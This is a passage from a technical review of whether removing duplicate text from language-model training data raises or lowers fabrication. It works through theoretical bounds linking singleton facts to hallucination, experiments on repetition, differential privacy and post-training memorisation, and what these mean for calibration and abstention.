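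K2-V2's developers also repeated facts in new wording. They had a language model write questions and answers about the better web pages, and appended these to another copy of each page. They used another language model to score how well the page supported the questions and answers in 8,000 of these documents, and the average was above 95%. The questions and answers aren't independent statements, because they come from the page itself and repeat its mistakes. But Allen-Zhu and Li found that including questions in the pretraining data greatly improved recall, so this kind of repetition may help a model more than another identical copy would.

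### How much the benchmarks reveal about facts

The tests used to choose these policies only partly measure factual knowledge. Of the eight benchmarks FineWeb's builders used, five test common sense, such as choosing a plausible end to a story or the right tool for a household task. Two contain school science questions, and the eighth is MMLU. All are multiple-choice, so none requires the model to produce a name or date from memory. FineWeb2's builders selected 84 tasks in nine languages, covering four categories, including general knowledge.

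Fang and colleagues' 22 tasks include quiz questions from the television show *Jeopardy!* and a task based on Wikidata, a database of facts. These come closer to testing recall, but the datasets are compared only on the average over all tasks. A corpus could raise that average by improving reading comprehension while making recall worse. Lovelace and colleagues measured perplexity and how well models predicted the correct answers to 19 tasks, and the experiment with 10% repeats measured only loss.

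None of these studies measured fabrication. Multiple-choice tests include the right answer among the options, and the usual scoring gives no credit for declining to answer. On a quiz question, a model that invents a wrong answer gets the same score as one that says it doesn't know. Two models with equal accuracy could therefore differ greatly in how often they fabricate. The higher MMLU scores from corpora with more duplicates are some evidence that the choice of pages affects what a model knows, but they don't establish that keeping or repeating copies reduces fabrication.

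## Why facts seen only once are linked to fabrication

A model that has learned arithmetic can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it anywhere, but no rule would give it the botanist's date of birth. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call the comparison a systematic fact and the birth date an arbitrary one. A model that hasn't learned an arbitrary fact must either guess or decline to answer, and a random guess at someone's birthday is wrong 364 times out of 365. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

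Both papers link the rate of such fabrications to the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of fact statements. Deleting copies can raise the singleton rate, so the theory seems to imply that deduplication makes models fabricate more.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 12 species appear in her notes only once. The probability that the next bird belongs to a species she hasn't recorded is then about 12%. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, as Skorski (2021) notes in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*. If n₁ items appear exactly once among n observations, the estimate is

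$$P(\text{next observation is new}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains the estimate as a leave-one-out test, which removes one sighting from the notes and checks whether its species appears among the other 99. If it doesn't, the species would have been new to someone who had seen only those 99. This is true of 12 of the 100 sightings, so the estimate is 12%. The reasoning requires the sightings to be independent, so that any one of them can be treated as the next.

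The estimate becomes more accurate as the sample grows. Kalai and Nachum restate a guarantee that, with 1,000 independent observations, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being within 16 percentage points of the true value. With a million, it has the same chance of being within about half a point.

The same reasoning applies to facts. If 20% of the factual statements in a large corpus give a fact that appears there only once, about 20% of further statements from the same source would give facts that the corpus doesn't contain. A bigger corpus may not lower this share much, because in many collections the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows.

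### The Kalai-Vempala bound

Kalai and Vempala consider a model that generates statements without a prompt. Its fabrication rate is the share of those statements that are false. They prove that this rate is at least the singleton rate minus the model's miscalibration, minus two terms that are usually small:

$$\text{fabrication rate} \ge \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

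Here n is the number of training documents, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and false statements outnumber true ones by at least eˢ to one. With a billion documents, a million falsehoods for every fact and δ = 0.01, the last two terms add up to about 0.05 percentage points.

Miscalibration here is a mismatch between two distributions over statements, and not a matter of how confident a model is in a single answer. One distribution, p, gives the frequency of each statement in the text from which the corpus is a sample. The other, g, gives the probability that the model generates each statement. To compare them, Kalai and Vempala group statements that the model generates with similar probability. Within each group B, they replace the true frequencies with their average and measure how far the model's probabilities are from it:

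$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{B}\sum_{y \in B}\left|\frac{p(B)}{|B|} - g(y)\right|$$

Suppose a model assigns one probability to every statement in its training data and another to every unseen statement. If unseen statements make up 20% of real text but only 5% of the model's output, each group's share is off by 15 points. The miscalibration is half the sum of these two gaps, or 15 points. With a singleton rate of 20%, the bound then allows a fabrication rate as low as 5%.

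This kind of calibration is a weak requirement. A model that gave every possible statement the same probability would be perfectly calibrated, but almost everything it generated would be false.

The proof starts with the Good-Turing estimate, which shows that the singleton rate is close to the share of real statements that are absent from the training data. A calibrated model has to generate unseen statements at about that rate, because averaging within groups can move only a little probability from the unseen statements to the comparatively few seen ones. Nothing in the training data separates the true unseen statements from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of the probability that the model gives to unseen statements falls on falsehoods.

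A later result shows that the last step doesn't need calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use g(U) for the total probability that a model gives to unseen statements. If K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen ones, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{fabrication rate} \ge g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\delta\,|U|}\right)$$

If K/|U| is one in a million and δ = 0.01, at least 99.99% of the probability a model assigns to statements absent from its training data goes to false ones. Under these assumptions, a model avoids fabrication entirely only if it never generates such statements. Miscalibration can lower the fabrication rate, but only by making the model generate fewer of them.

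### What the bound assumes

Kalai and Vempala's result depends on these assumptions:

- The training documents are independent draws from one unchanging distribution.
- Each document contains at most one fact.
- Every statement in the training data is true.
- False statements greatly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and none is expected to be more frequent than another.
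- The model generates text without a prompt.

Several of these simplifications make the task easier than it is in practice. Real corpora contain errors that a model can reproduce, so a minimum fabrication rate that holds for perfect data is, if anything, too low for real data. But Kalai and Vempala concede that having several facts in one document might reduce fabrication, in which case their minimum wouldn't apply.

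The assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true is reasonable for birthdays but fails where facts follow patterns. For example, a chemist can often guess which compounds are likely to exist. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that this assumption leaves a model almost no chance of stating a true fact it hasn't seen. They instead assume a set of plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. Within that set, the expected ratio of true new statements to false ones lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model makes one discovery for each fabrication on average.

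Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, using datasets in which they controlled the singleton rate. Models trained on data with more singletons produced more correct answers from test sets that postdated the models' knowledge. So a high singleton rate, which is associated with more new statements, isn't always a defect. How many of those statements are true depends largely on the subject, and almost none would be true for birth dates.

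### Questions and abstention

People usually ask a chatbot something, and it can reply that it doesn't know. The 2025 paper extends the theory to both. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers, and the training data contains either that answer or "I don't know". A question counts as a singleton if the training data answers it exactly once, ignoring any "I don't know". For N training examples, the share of the model's responses that are wrong is, with 99% probability, at least

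$$\text{error rate} \ge \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - m$$

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and m is a narrower measure of miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. With a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples, the error rate is at least 18.9% minus m. With a million examples, the term that depends on N is already about 12 points, so the result is informative only for large datasets.

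Kalai and colleagues derive this by comparing generation with classification. Their classification task is to label answers as valid or invalid when half are correct and half are random errors. Any language model can be used as the classifier by labeling an answer valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They prove that a model's error rate in generation is at least about twice its error rate in this classification, minus a term for miscalibration. If the training data never mentions a person's birthday, the labels can't be better than chance on average, so half of them are wrong. Doubling that gives an error rate of one, so a model that answers birthday questions as often as they are answered in its training data will get almost all of these unseen birthdays wrong.

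The miscalibration m is the difference between how often the model generates answers above that probability threshold and how often such answers appear in real text. Ordinary pretraining should keep m small. If the two frequencies differed, scaling the model's probabilities for those answers up or down would reduce the loss, and training tends to make such easy improvements.

The paper also describes a calibrated learner that comes close to this minimum. It memorizes every answer it has seen, even once. On other questions, it responds "I don't know" as often as people do in the source text and otherwise picks a possible answer at random. Its error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so no higher minimum holds in general. Its errors all concern people it has never seen, not those who appear once in its training data. In this theory, singletons measure what is missing from the corpus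 and aren't themselves the facts that a model gets wrong.

### The argument from deduplication to fabrication

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birth dates. It mentions 200 people once each. Another 100 people appear three times each, in copies of a single text, and 50 people appear ten times each, in independent statements. The singleton rate is 200 out of 1,000 statements, or 20%.

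Removing the copies deletes two of the three statements about each of the 100 people. That leaves 800 statements and turns those people into singletons:

| Version of the corpus | Statements | People who appear once | Singleton rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Copies removed | 800 | 300 | 37.5% |
| All statements of the same fact merged | 350 | 350 | 100% |

One argument against deduplication is that a calibrated model fabricates at least at about the singleton rate, and removing copies raises that rate from 20% to 37.5%, nearly doubling the minimum fabrication rate. By this argument, developers who want models to fabricate less should keep the copies. Kalai and Vempala don't make this argument, but they mention removing duplicates when they discuss why a corpus that covers much of the web might still contain facts that appear only once.

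The percentages hold only for a much larger corpus with the same proportions. With 1,000 statements and 99% confidence, the term of the Kalai-Vempala bound that depends on the number of statements, n, is almost 20 percentage points, which cancels nearly all of the minimum for the original corpus. With a billion statements, the term is negligible.

### Copies are not independent draws

The Good-Turing estimate assumes independent observations, and copies aren't independent. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real training data "contains duplicates and is not i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed).

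Pananjady and colleagues show that repetition can badly distort the estimate. A version of their example has 10,000 equally common items and 1,000 observations, each with a 90% chance of repeating the one before and a 10% chance of being a fresh random draw. The observations then include only about 100 different items, so about 99% of further fresh draws would be new. But an item appears just once only if another fresh draw immediately follows it, so only about 10 of the 1,000 observations are singletons. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore about 1%, when the right answer is about 99%. Collapsing each run of repeats into one observation leaves about 100 observations, nearly all of them singletons, and the estimate is then about right.

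Deduplication makes the same correction in the birth-date corpus. The 300 copied statements come from only 100 originals, so they provide only 100 independent observations. Counting each original once corrects the estimate from 20% to 37.5%. This is the estimated share of new independent statements that would be about someone not yet in the corpus.

Pananjady and colleagues' own remedy leaves the copies in place. When it checks whether an item appears elsewhere, it ignores neighboring observations that might depend on that item, which in this corpus would be the other copies of the same text. All 300 copied statements would count as new, along with the 200 single ones, giving 50%. This figure estimates the share of new pages, including copies, that would be about someone not yet in the corpus. On either measure, the original corpus leaves far more unseen than the 20% estimated from its singleton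 rate.

The corpus covers the same 350 people before and after deduplication, so the learner that memorizes everything it sees could answer the same questions from either version. The rise from 20% to 37.5% therefore reflects a better estimate of a gap that hasn't grown.

Although deleting copies corrects an underestimate, merging independent statements of the same fact produces an overestimate, because it discards the evidence that some people are mentioned repeatedly. If software merged all such statements, each of the 350 people would appear once and the singleton rate would be 100%. By that estimate, the next writer would be certain to mention someone new, even though ten writers had independently mentioned each of 50 people. The bound doesn't apply to such a corpus, because it is no longer a set of independent draws.

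### A higher minimum is not a higher rate

Even if the minimum rose from 20% to 37.5%, the actual rate might not rise. A model could fabricate 45% of the time after training on the original corpus and 40% after training on the deduplicated one, and both rates would satisfy the bound. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, chose not to treat the bound as an equation because the relationship varied too much with the model and the data.

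Actual rates can be well above the minimum because models also fabricate for reasons that the theory leaves out. Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, although Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for this, since such references usually appear in many places. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. A small model could invent the botanist's birth date for the same reason, even though that date isn't a singleton.

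Copies may also help a model with limited memory. The ideal learner needs to see a fact only once, but a real model might recall fewer of the 100 copied birth dates after one exposure than after three, and invent the rest. These extra errors wouldn't follow from the singleton rate, and their number would depend on how much the two extra exposures had helped.

Developers could more than offset this drawback by filling the saved space with new text. If they replace the 200 deleted statements with 200 new independent ones, the 37.5% estimate implies that up to about 75 of these would concern people the corpus hadn't covered. The corpus would then cover up to about 425 people instead of 350, though the singleton rate might hardly change.

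Copies could also reduce fabrication by making a model miscalibrated. A model that treats the copies as independent may give only 20% of its probability to unseen people, although they would account for 50% of new pages. This is a miscalibration of at least 30 points, and the bound then allows a fabrication rate of 20%. A calibrated model trained on the deduplicated corpus would have a fabrication rate of at least 37.5%. For text generated without a prompt, the argument's conclusion could therefore be correct even though its reasoning about singletons is not.

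This advantage doesn't help much when someone asks a question. The first model fabricates less because more of its output repeats the copied statements. If asked about a person whom neither corpus mentions, both models would have to guess or decline. The 2025 version covers questions, but it assumes that they come up as often as they do in the training data, and users don't choose their questions in proportion to what a crawler copied.

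### Models that decline to answer

Neither version of the theory shows that every model must fabricate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would make no errors of this kind if it looked up answers in a fixed database, used a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise replied "I don't know". But it would be badly calibrated as a model of its training text, because people writing on the web rarely say that they don't know someone's birthday.

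Pretraining pushes a model to imitate its training text, so the conclusion applies most directly to models that have had no further training. Developers can then train a model to decline when it would otherwise guess, although it will match the training text less closely. If this works well, a higher singleton rate leads to more replies of "I don't know" rather than more false dates. Deduplication could still reduce how many questions the model answers correctly if it weakened recall of the copied facts.

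Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had little incentive to train models this way. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". On those tests, even a guess with a one in 365 chance of being right raises the expected score. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question, awarding one point for a correct answer and none for declining, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error, which is nine points when t = 0.9. At that threshold, a random guess at a birthday would lose almost nine points on average, and answering would raise the expected score only if the model had more than a 90% chance of being right.

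## Experiments that changed repetition and measured fabrication

According to the Kalai-Vempala bound, the minimum fabrication rate falls when the training data has fewer singletons (facts that appear exactly once) or when the model is worse calibrated. Repetition can cause both. Miao and Kearns tested the two effects separately and found that repetition can reduce fabrication, but in some models it increased it.

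### Film facts in a two-word model

The simplest models Miao and Kearns tested were bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. The training data consisted of lists from a film database, each giving an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Miao and Kearns made some lists much more frequent than others, and varied how uneven the frequencies were to get different singleton rates. Each model trained on 10,000 lists and then generated 10,000. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated lists that were false rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

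A bigram model produces false lists by joining parts of true ones. Suppose the data contains two dramas, one from 1994 and one from 2003, and each appears once. After the word "drama", the model picks either year with equal probability, whichever film it started with, so half of its lists are false. If the 1994 film instead appears nine times and the 2003 film once, the model starts with the 1994 film 90% of the time and picks 1994 after "drama" 90% of the time, so only 18% of its lists are false.

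When given the opening of the 2003 film's list, however, the model now produces the wrong year nine times in ten, up from five in ten. Repetition can therefore make a model's unprompted output more accurate without adding to its knowledge, while making its answers about rarer facts worse.

This first experiment also imitates deduplication poorly. Every dataset had 10,000 lists, so datasets with more repetition contained fewer different facts. Deduplication removes statements but leaves the same facts, as long as it removes only genuine duplicates. A closer test would be to train one model on a dataset with repeats and another on the same dataset with the repeats removed.

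In another experiment, Miao and Kearns kept the singleton rate fixed and deliberately miscalibrated the models. They took a bigram model trained on 5,000 lists and increased its counts as if some of those lists had appeared one more time. Doing this for 312 lists, about 6% of the data, halved fabrication in some cases. The effect was strongest when the singleton rate was high. When they did it for every list, fabrication returned to its starting level, because doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities unchanged. The paper is inconsistent about what happens in between, with fabrication rising at first in the description of the method but falling in the results.

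### Repeating one biography in twenty

Miao and Kearns then studied fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned two sizes of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2, all with fewer than a billion parameters, on invented biographies. Each gave a name and six details, such as a birth date, hometown and employer. The researchers measured fabrication in biographies that the models generated freely and, separately, how often the models incorrectly completed prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is".

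The most quoted result comes from training T5-Small on a dataset with a singleton rate of about 28%. Miao and Kearns weighted every biography equally for the first two-thirds of training, then picked 5% at random and repeated them ten times per epoch. Fabrication fell by about 40%. In a dataset of 10,000 biographies, 500 repeated ten times make up about a third of the examples in each epoch, so this was a large change to the training mix.

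The paper reports that accuracy did not fall from its level just before the repetition began. However, the error rate on prompts then stayed roughly constant, whereas without repetition it kept falling. With repetition, the model fabricated less but missed some improvement in recall.

The timing of the repetition mattered, and it mattered differently for the two families:

| Models | Repetition late in training | Repetition early in training | Both |
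|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | Less fabrication | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large | More fabrication | 8–10% less fabrication | Little or no change |

The GPT-2 results are probably more relevant to chatbots because GPT-2, like most chatbots, predicts each token from the ones before it. T5 processes the whole input with one part of the network and writes its output with another. A developer who copied the late repetition that worked for T5-Small could therefore make a chatbot fabricate more.

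Miao and Kearns suggest that the two designs respond differently to uneven frequencies, and they advise developers to choose the timing to suit the design. But they tested only one model family of each design, so the results could equally be due to some other difference between T5 and GPT-2, such as their original training data.

Some settings gave larger reductions, up to 62%, but took 2.5 times as much computation. Miao and Kearns state that repetition reduced fabrication significantly in six of eight configurations, but the test they describe compares miscalibration, not fabrication, before and after the repetition. This weakens the statistical evidence for their claim.

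### How repetition could reduce fabrication, and its cost

In Miao and Kearns's explanation, repetition moves probability towards facts the model has learned well. Seeing a biography ten times makes the model more confident in it. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one, less is left for uncertain statements, where the model can hardly tell true facts it saw only once from plausible falsehoods. With this shift in probability, the model produces well-learned facts more often when it generates text freely.

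The risk is that the model keeps returning to the repeated facts. Miao and Kearns compare this with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified a single internal feature. Counting how many of the generated biographies describe the repeated people would show how much of the 40% reduction comes from the model returning to those people.

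Repetition might also suppress new statements that are true. In Uzunoglu and colleagues' theory, miscalibration lowers the guaranteed minimum of both true and false new statements. In their experiments on chemical formulas and DNA, the link between singletons and correct new answers weakened when repeated training worsened the models' calibration. This could matter for a model that proposes new materials, but hardly for birth dates, which a model can't work out.

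Miao and Kearns expect that repeating singletons, the examples that appear only once, would work better than repeating random examples, because random selection wastes repetitions on facts the model already knows. They haven't tested this. On a web corpus, repeating singletons would mean repeating a private phone number that appears once as well as obscure facts, and the model would become more likely to reproduce the number.

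They present their findings as a challenge to "universal deduplication policies". That goes beyond the evidence, because they repeated examples during fine-tuning and never compared models pretrained on original and deduplicated versions of a corpus. The texts that get copied on the web are also far from a random sample. Extra copies of the wedding advertisement, for example, would mainly make a model better at reciting it. Developers can also still repeat documents deliberately after deduplication, as FineWeb2 shows. The experiments give reason to doubt that keeping one copy of everything is always best, but they don't support keeping every copy a crawler collects.

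In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh and colleagues tried to repeat the bigram result and found a smaller effect. They used 200 training statements, each combining a person, a food and a place, and designated 2,000 of the 25,000 possible combinations as true. Repeating some of the statements ten times reduced fabrication modestly, and the rate didn't fall steadily as they repeated more of the statements. Their dataset was much smaller than Miao and Kearns's, which may explain part of the difference. They did not try to reproduce the fine-tuning results.

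### What happens when noise hides rare facts

Ramesh and colleagues mainly studied the noise that differential privacy adds during training. When they added noise to the counts of their bigram models, fabrication rose steadily with the amount of noise. Noise makes a model miscalibrated, as repetition does, so miscalibration alone doesn't protect against fabrication. Repetition concentrates probability on statements from the training data, while noise spreads some of it to combinations that never occurred there.

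They also compared Google's privately trained VaultGemma with ordinary models. Each model received the title of a Wikipedia article and had to write the article. Another language model then split the text into separate claims and checked them against the real article. These are the average percentages of claims that passed:

| Articles | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, created after 2020 | 51.9 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
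| Science, created after 2020 | 50.4 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles | 26.6 | 22.0 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma did no better on science than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, even though VaultGemma's training data probably included the science articles and GPT-2 XL's could not have. GPT-2 XL wasn't necessarily guessing, because other pages may have covered the same subjects before 2019.

Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mix of data as VaultGemma and also scored well above it, but it has about twice as many parameters.

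Ramesh and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles absent from its original training data. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its claims about AI topics passed. Fine-tuning without differential privacy raised this to 37.7%. With differential privacy, the figure was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at the stricter ε = 8, where training on the articles brought no measurable improvement in accuracy. The differences on science topics were smaller, with 56.1% of claims passing without privacy, 53.6% at ε = 16 and 53.5% at ε = 8.

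Human annotators also judged the private model less accurate in its better articles, though their ratings only partly agreed with the automatic scores. Some errors recurred across outputs. When asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, both private models described a video game with an invented developer or invented types of enemies. The non-private model correctly described AlphaEvolve as a model but got its use wrong.

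Ramesh and colleagues link the extra fabrication to flatter probability distributions. In the privately fine-tuned versions of GPT-J, it took more tokens to make up 90% of the probability at each position. Suppose a model gives the correct year a probability of 0.9, and training noise lowers this to 0.5 and spreads the rest over twenty other years. The correct year is still by far the most likely answer, but a model that samples its answers will be wrong half the time.

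Private fine-tuning also flattened the distributions on articles from GPT-J's original training data, but fabrication hardly changed there, so flatness alone doesn't explain the results. The ranking of likely tokens was better preserved on those articles than on the new ones, where more of the probability went to wrong alternatives.

### How much repetition overcomes the noise

In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues varied repetition directly. They trained GPT-2 for 15 epochs on invented facts, such as the capital of an imaginary country, with each fact appearing between 1 and 60 times per epoch. They counted facts at a given frequency as learned if the model gave the right answers an average probability of at least 0.5.

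Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per epoch, or 15 times in all. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per epoch, or 900 in all. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even after 900 exposures. A GPT-2 with random starting weights learned facts only with the lightest noise, at ε = 1,311, which offers practically no privacy guarantee, and it needed 30 appearances per epoch. For the pretrained model at the same setting, the paper gives this number as 30 in one sentence and 7 in another.

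These thresholds come from five facts at each frequency and don't carry over to large-scale training. VaultGemma has a stricter guarantee, ε ≤ 2, yet can answer some general-knowledge questions. The exact thresholds are less reliable than the general finding that a model needs more exposures to a fact when noise hides part of what it could learn from each one. But repeating the fact also weakens its privacy guarantee.

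The private models generated false information instead of just omitting what they had failed to learn. This matters for deduplication because, if removing copies makes a model forget the name in a wire story, it may likewise supply another name. Ramesh and colleagues did not test whether training models to express uncertainty would prevent this.

### Fabrication that appears along with knowledge

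Learning more facts can also make a model more confident about things it doesn't know. Zucchet and colleagues tracked this in a 44-million-parameter model trained on invented biographies of 64,000 people. They also tested it on 16,000 people who never appeared in the training data. The test sentences used different wording from the training sentences, so the model could not succeed by memorizing sentences.

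Early in training, the model learned only how common each birthplace, employer or other detail was overall. If there had been 200 equally common birthplaces, it would have given each a probability of 0.5% for every person. Later, at about the same time as it began to learn about individuals, it started to give high probabilities to wrong details about people who were not in its training data. The early model would also have produced false birthplaces if it had to name one, but it gave each birthplace only the probability that matched how common it was.

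The model was still less confident about people who weren't in its training data than about people who were, including when Zucchet and colleagues gradually increased the population. Its confidence therefore gave some indication of whether an answer came from that data.

When Zucchet and colleagues later fine-tuned the model on new people, its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), which studied how fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts causes fabrication, found a similar problem. With more repetition, its 1.5-billion-parameter model went from answering about half of the training questions on new facts correctly after three epochs to over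 95% after twenty, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same.

Fine-tuning on people whom the model had already seen worked much better. Zucchet and colleagues used a population of 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the rest. The model learned the frequent people well but got only about half of the others' details right. Further training on the others raised accuracy on them to nearly 70% without the sudden collapse. This gives some support to Miao and Kearns's idea of repeating facts that a model has rarely seen, though the test measured recall, not fabrication.

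They also found that early repetition helped. A model that trained first on a smaller group and then on all 128,000 people recalled about 95% of the details. Early repetition also worked better than late repetition in the GPT-2 models, but the reason may be different. In Zucchet and colleagues' model, early repetition shortened the initial period when the model learned nothing about individuals, and a pretrained GPT-2 should already be past that stage.

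### Models that memorize their own false statements

Developers can also unintentionally add false statements to the training text. Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, and developers often train them with reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. If a model writes in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona but still answers correctly, training makes the whole output more likely, including the false statement.

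Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models retain false statements they generate during post-training. They trained six open models on questions about stories or general knowledge and used GPT-4.1 mini to find false statements in the models' reasoning. Between a quarter and just over half of the reasoning sentences contained one. They turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question with three plausible alternatives, and compared how often a model chose the false statement before and after the training step that rewarded it.

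The share rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points. It rose by only 0.17 points for false statements that the models had generated on questions outside the training set, so a general change in the models' confidence probably doesn't explain the increase. The increase persisted through another epoch of training.

A model memorized a false statement about as strongly when it corrected itself later in its reasoning as when it did not. This memorization was strongest on the hardest questions, possibly because the training algorithm reinforces a correct answer more when most of the model's attempts fail.

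Models also became less likely to reject the false statements. When Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one alternative with "None of the above", the share of questions on which models chose that option fell by an average of 7.23 points after training.

Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that a multiple-choice test can't show how often a model would make the same false statement in conversation, but they found that the probability of generating the statements in response to the original questions also rose sharply. They didn't vary the number of repetitions, so the study doesn't estimate how many exposures it takes for a model to memorize a false statement. Deduplicating the pretraining corpus can't remove these statements, because the model produces them after pretraining.

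### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare fabrication rates between a model pretrained on a corpus and one pretrained on its deduplicated version. The closest evidence comes from *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), which describes models trained from scratch on a database of linked facts, so each generated fact could be checked against the training data. The fabrication rate approached its minimum only after 20 or more epochs, and it rose when more facts were added to the training data.

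This is evidence that many exposures can reduce fabrication about facts in the training data. But the experiment repeated a whole database of facts, while web duplication repeats only some texts.

Pairs of models trained with and without deduplication, suitable for such an experiment, already exist. *Pythia* (2023) reports results for models trained on the original and deduplicated Pile, using tests such as predicting a missing word, answering science questions and solving logic problems. Penedo and colleagues trained models in several languages on 350 billion tokens from before and after deduplication, but they too compared general performance rather than fabrication.

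To test the Pythia pairs for fabrication, researchers would need to ask about invented people as well as real facts, and count false answers separately from refusals. They would also need to account for the deduplicated models' extra half epoch of training, or compare only checkpoints from before it began.

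## What deduplication means for calibration and honesty

Testing the Pythia pairs would show whether deduplication changes how often a model gives false answers, but assessing honesty would also require measuring how confident the model is in those answers and whether it declines to answer when it lacks the information.

### Two kinds of calibration, and abstention

In the Kalai-Vempala bound, calibration refers to how closely a model's overall output matches the kind of text in its corpus. Output that matched the corpus perfectly would still be only as accurate as the corpus itself.

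The more common meaning concerns single answers. A model is calibrated in this sense if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. To measure this, researchers sort n answers into groups B by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{B} \frac{|B|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B) - \text{confidence}(B)\bigr|$$

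Abstention is a separate matter, because a model with perfectly calibrated confidence can still answer every question.

One of these properties can improve while another gets worse. In the invented example below, a model is asked for the birthdays of 100 people, 60 of which it has learned. Its developers then repeat some of the training examples, which halves its fabrication in free text but makes it confident about birthdays it never learned. The figures don't account for lucky guesses.

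| | Before repetition | After repetition |
|---|---|---|
| False statements in free text | 20% | 10% |
| Birthdays it gets right, out of 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Confidence in a guessed birthday | 0.3% | 70% |
| ECE | about 0 | 28 points |
| False answers if it must always answer | 40 | 40 |
| False answers if it declines below 50% confidence | 0 | 40 |

The repetition makes the model's free text more accurate, which helps someone who reads only that text. But it also makes the model less honest, because the model now presents guesses as knowledge, and a rule that would have caught all 40 errors catches none.

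The 70% figure is an assumption. Miao and Kearns measured miscalibration of the model's overall output, which doesn't show whether their models became overconfident in particular answers. They note that a model can do well on prompted recall while fabricating a lot in free text, or the reverse.

Training a model to decline makes its output less like the source text, but this miscalibration doesn't mislead anyone.

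### Whether confidence follows accuracy or frequency

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that models that have had only pretraining can be well calibrated on single answers when confidence is measured by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning. If half of such a model's samples name Leeds as a person's birthplace, that answer should be right about half the time. The paper treats this calibration as one measure of how closely the model's distribution matches that of its pretraining text. Deduplication changes that text, so it also changes what the model's confidence reflects.

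Studies disagree about whether the confidence that models state in words tracks correctness. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that four families of open models reported more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. The area under the ROC curve was 0.28 to 0.36, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found areas of 0.956 and 0.937 for two model families on 100 quiz questions. Differences in the questions may explain much of the gap. The estimates from Meyer and colleagues are also imprecise, because their models made only nine and eight errors.

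Meyer and colleagues also generated three extra answers to each question. For four of the nine errors and two of the eight, all three matched the wrong answer. Like several copies of one article, several answers from one model aren't independent evidence.

Frequency seems to raise a model's confidence even when its answer is wrong. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six chat models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured confidence as the average probability of an answer's tokens and counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer. Among wrong answers about films and songs, confidence rose with this count in every model, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.66. The link mostly disappeared for basketball players, whose names seldom appear alongside any city. It was no weaker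 in larger models of the same family.

This pattern would explain why a model might confidently name a film's producer as its director. But it is a correlation, and Wikipedia counts are only a rough guide to what a model saw in training. The paper also claims that wrong answers tend to be more popular than right ones, but this doesn't hold everywhere. When ChatGPT named the wrong director for a film, that person was typically much less well known than the correct one.

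### One witness or six

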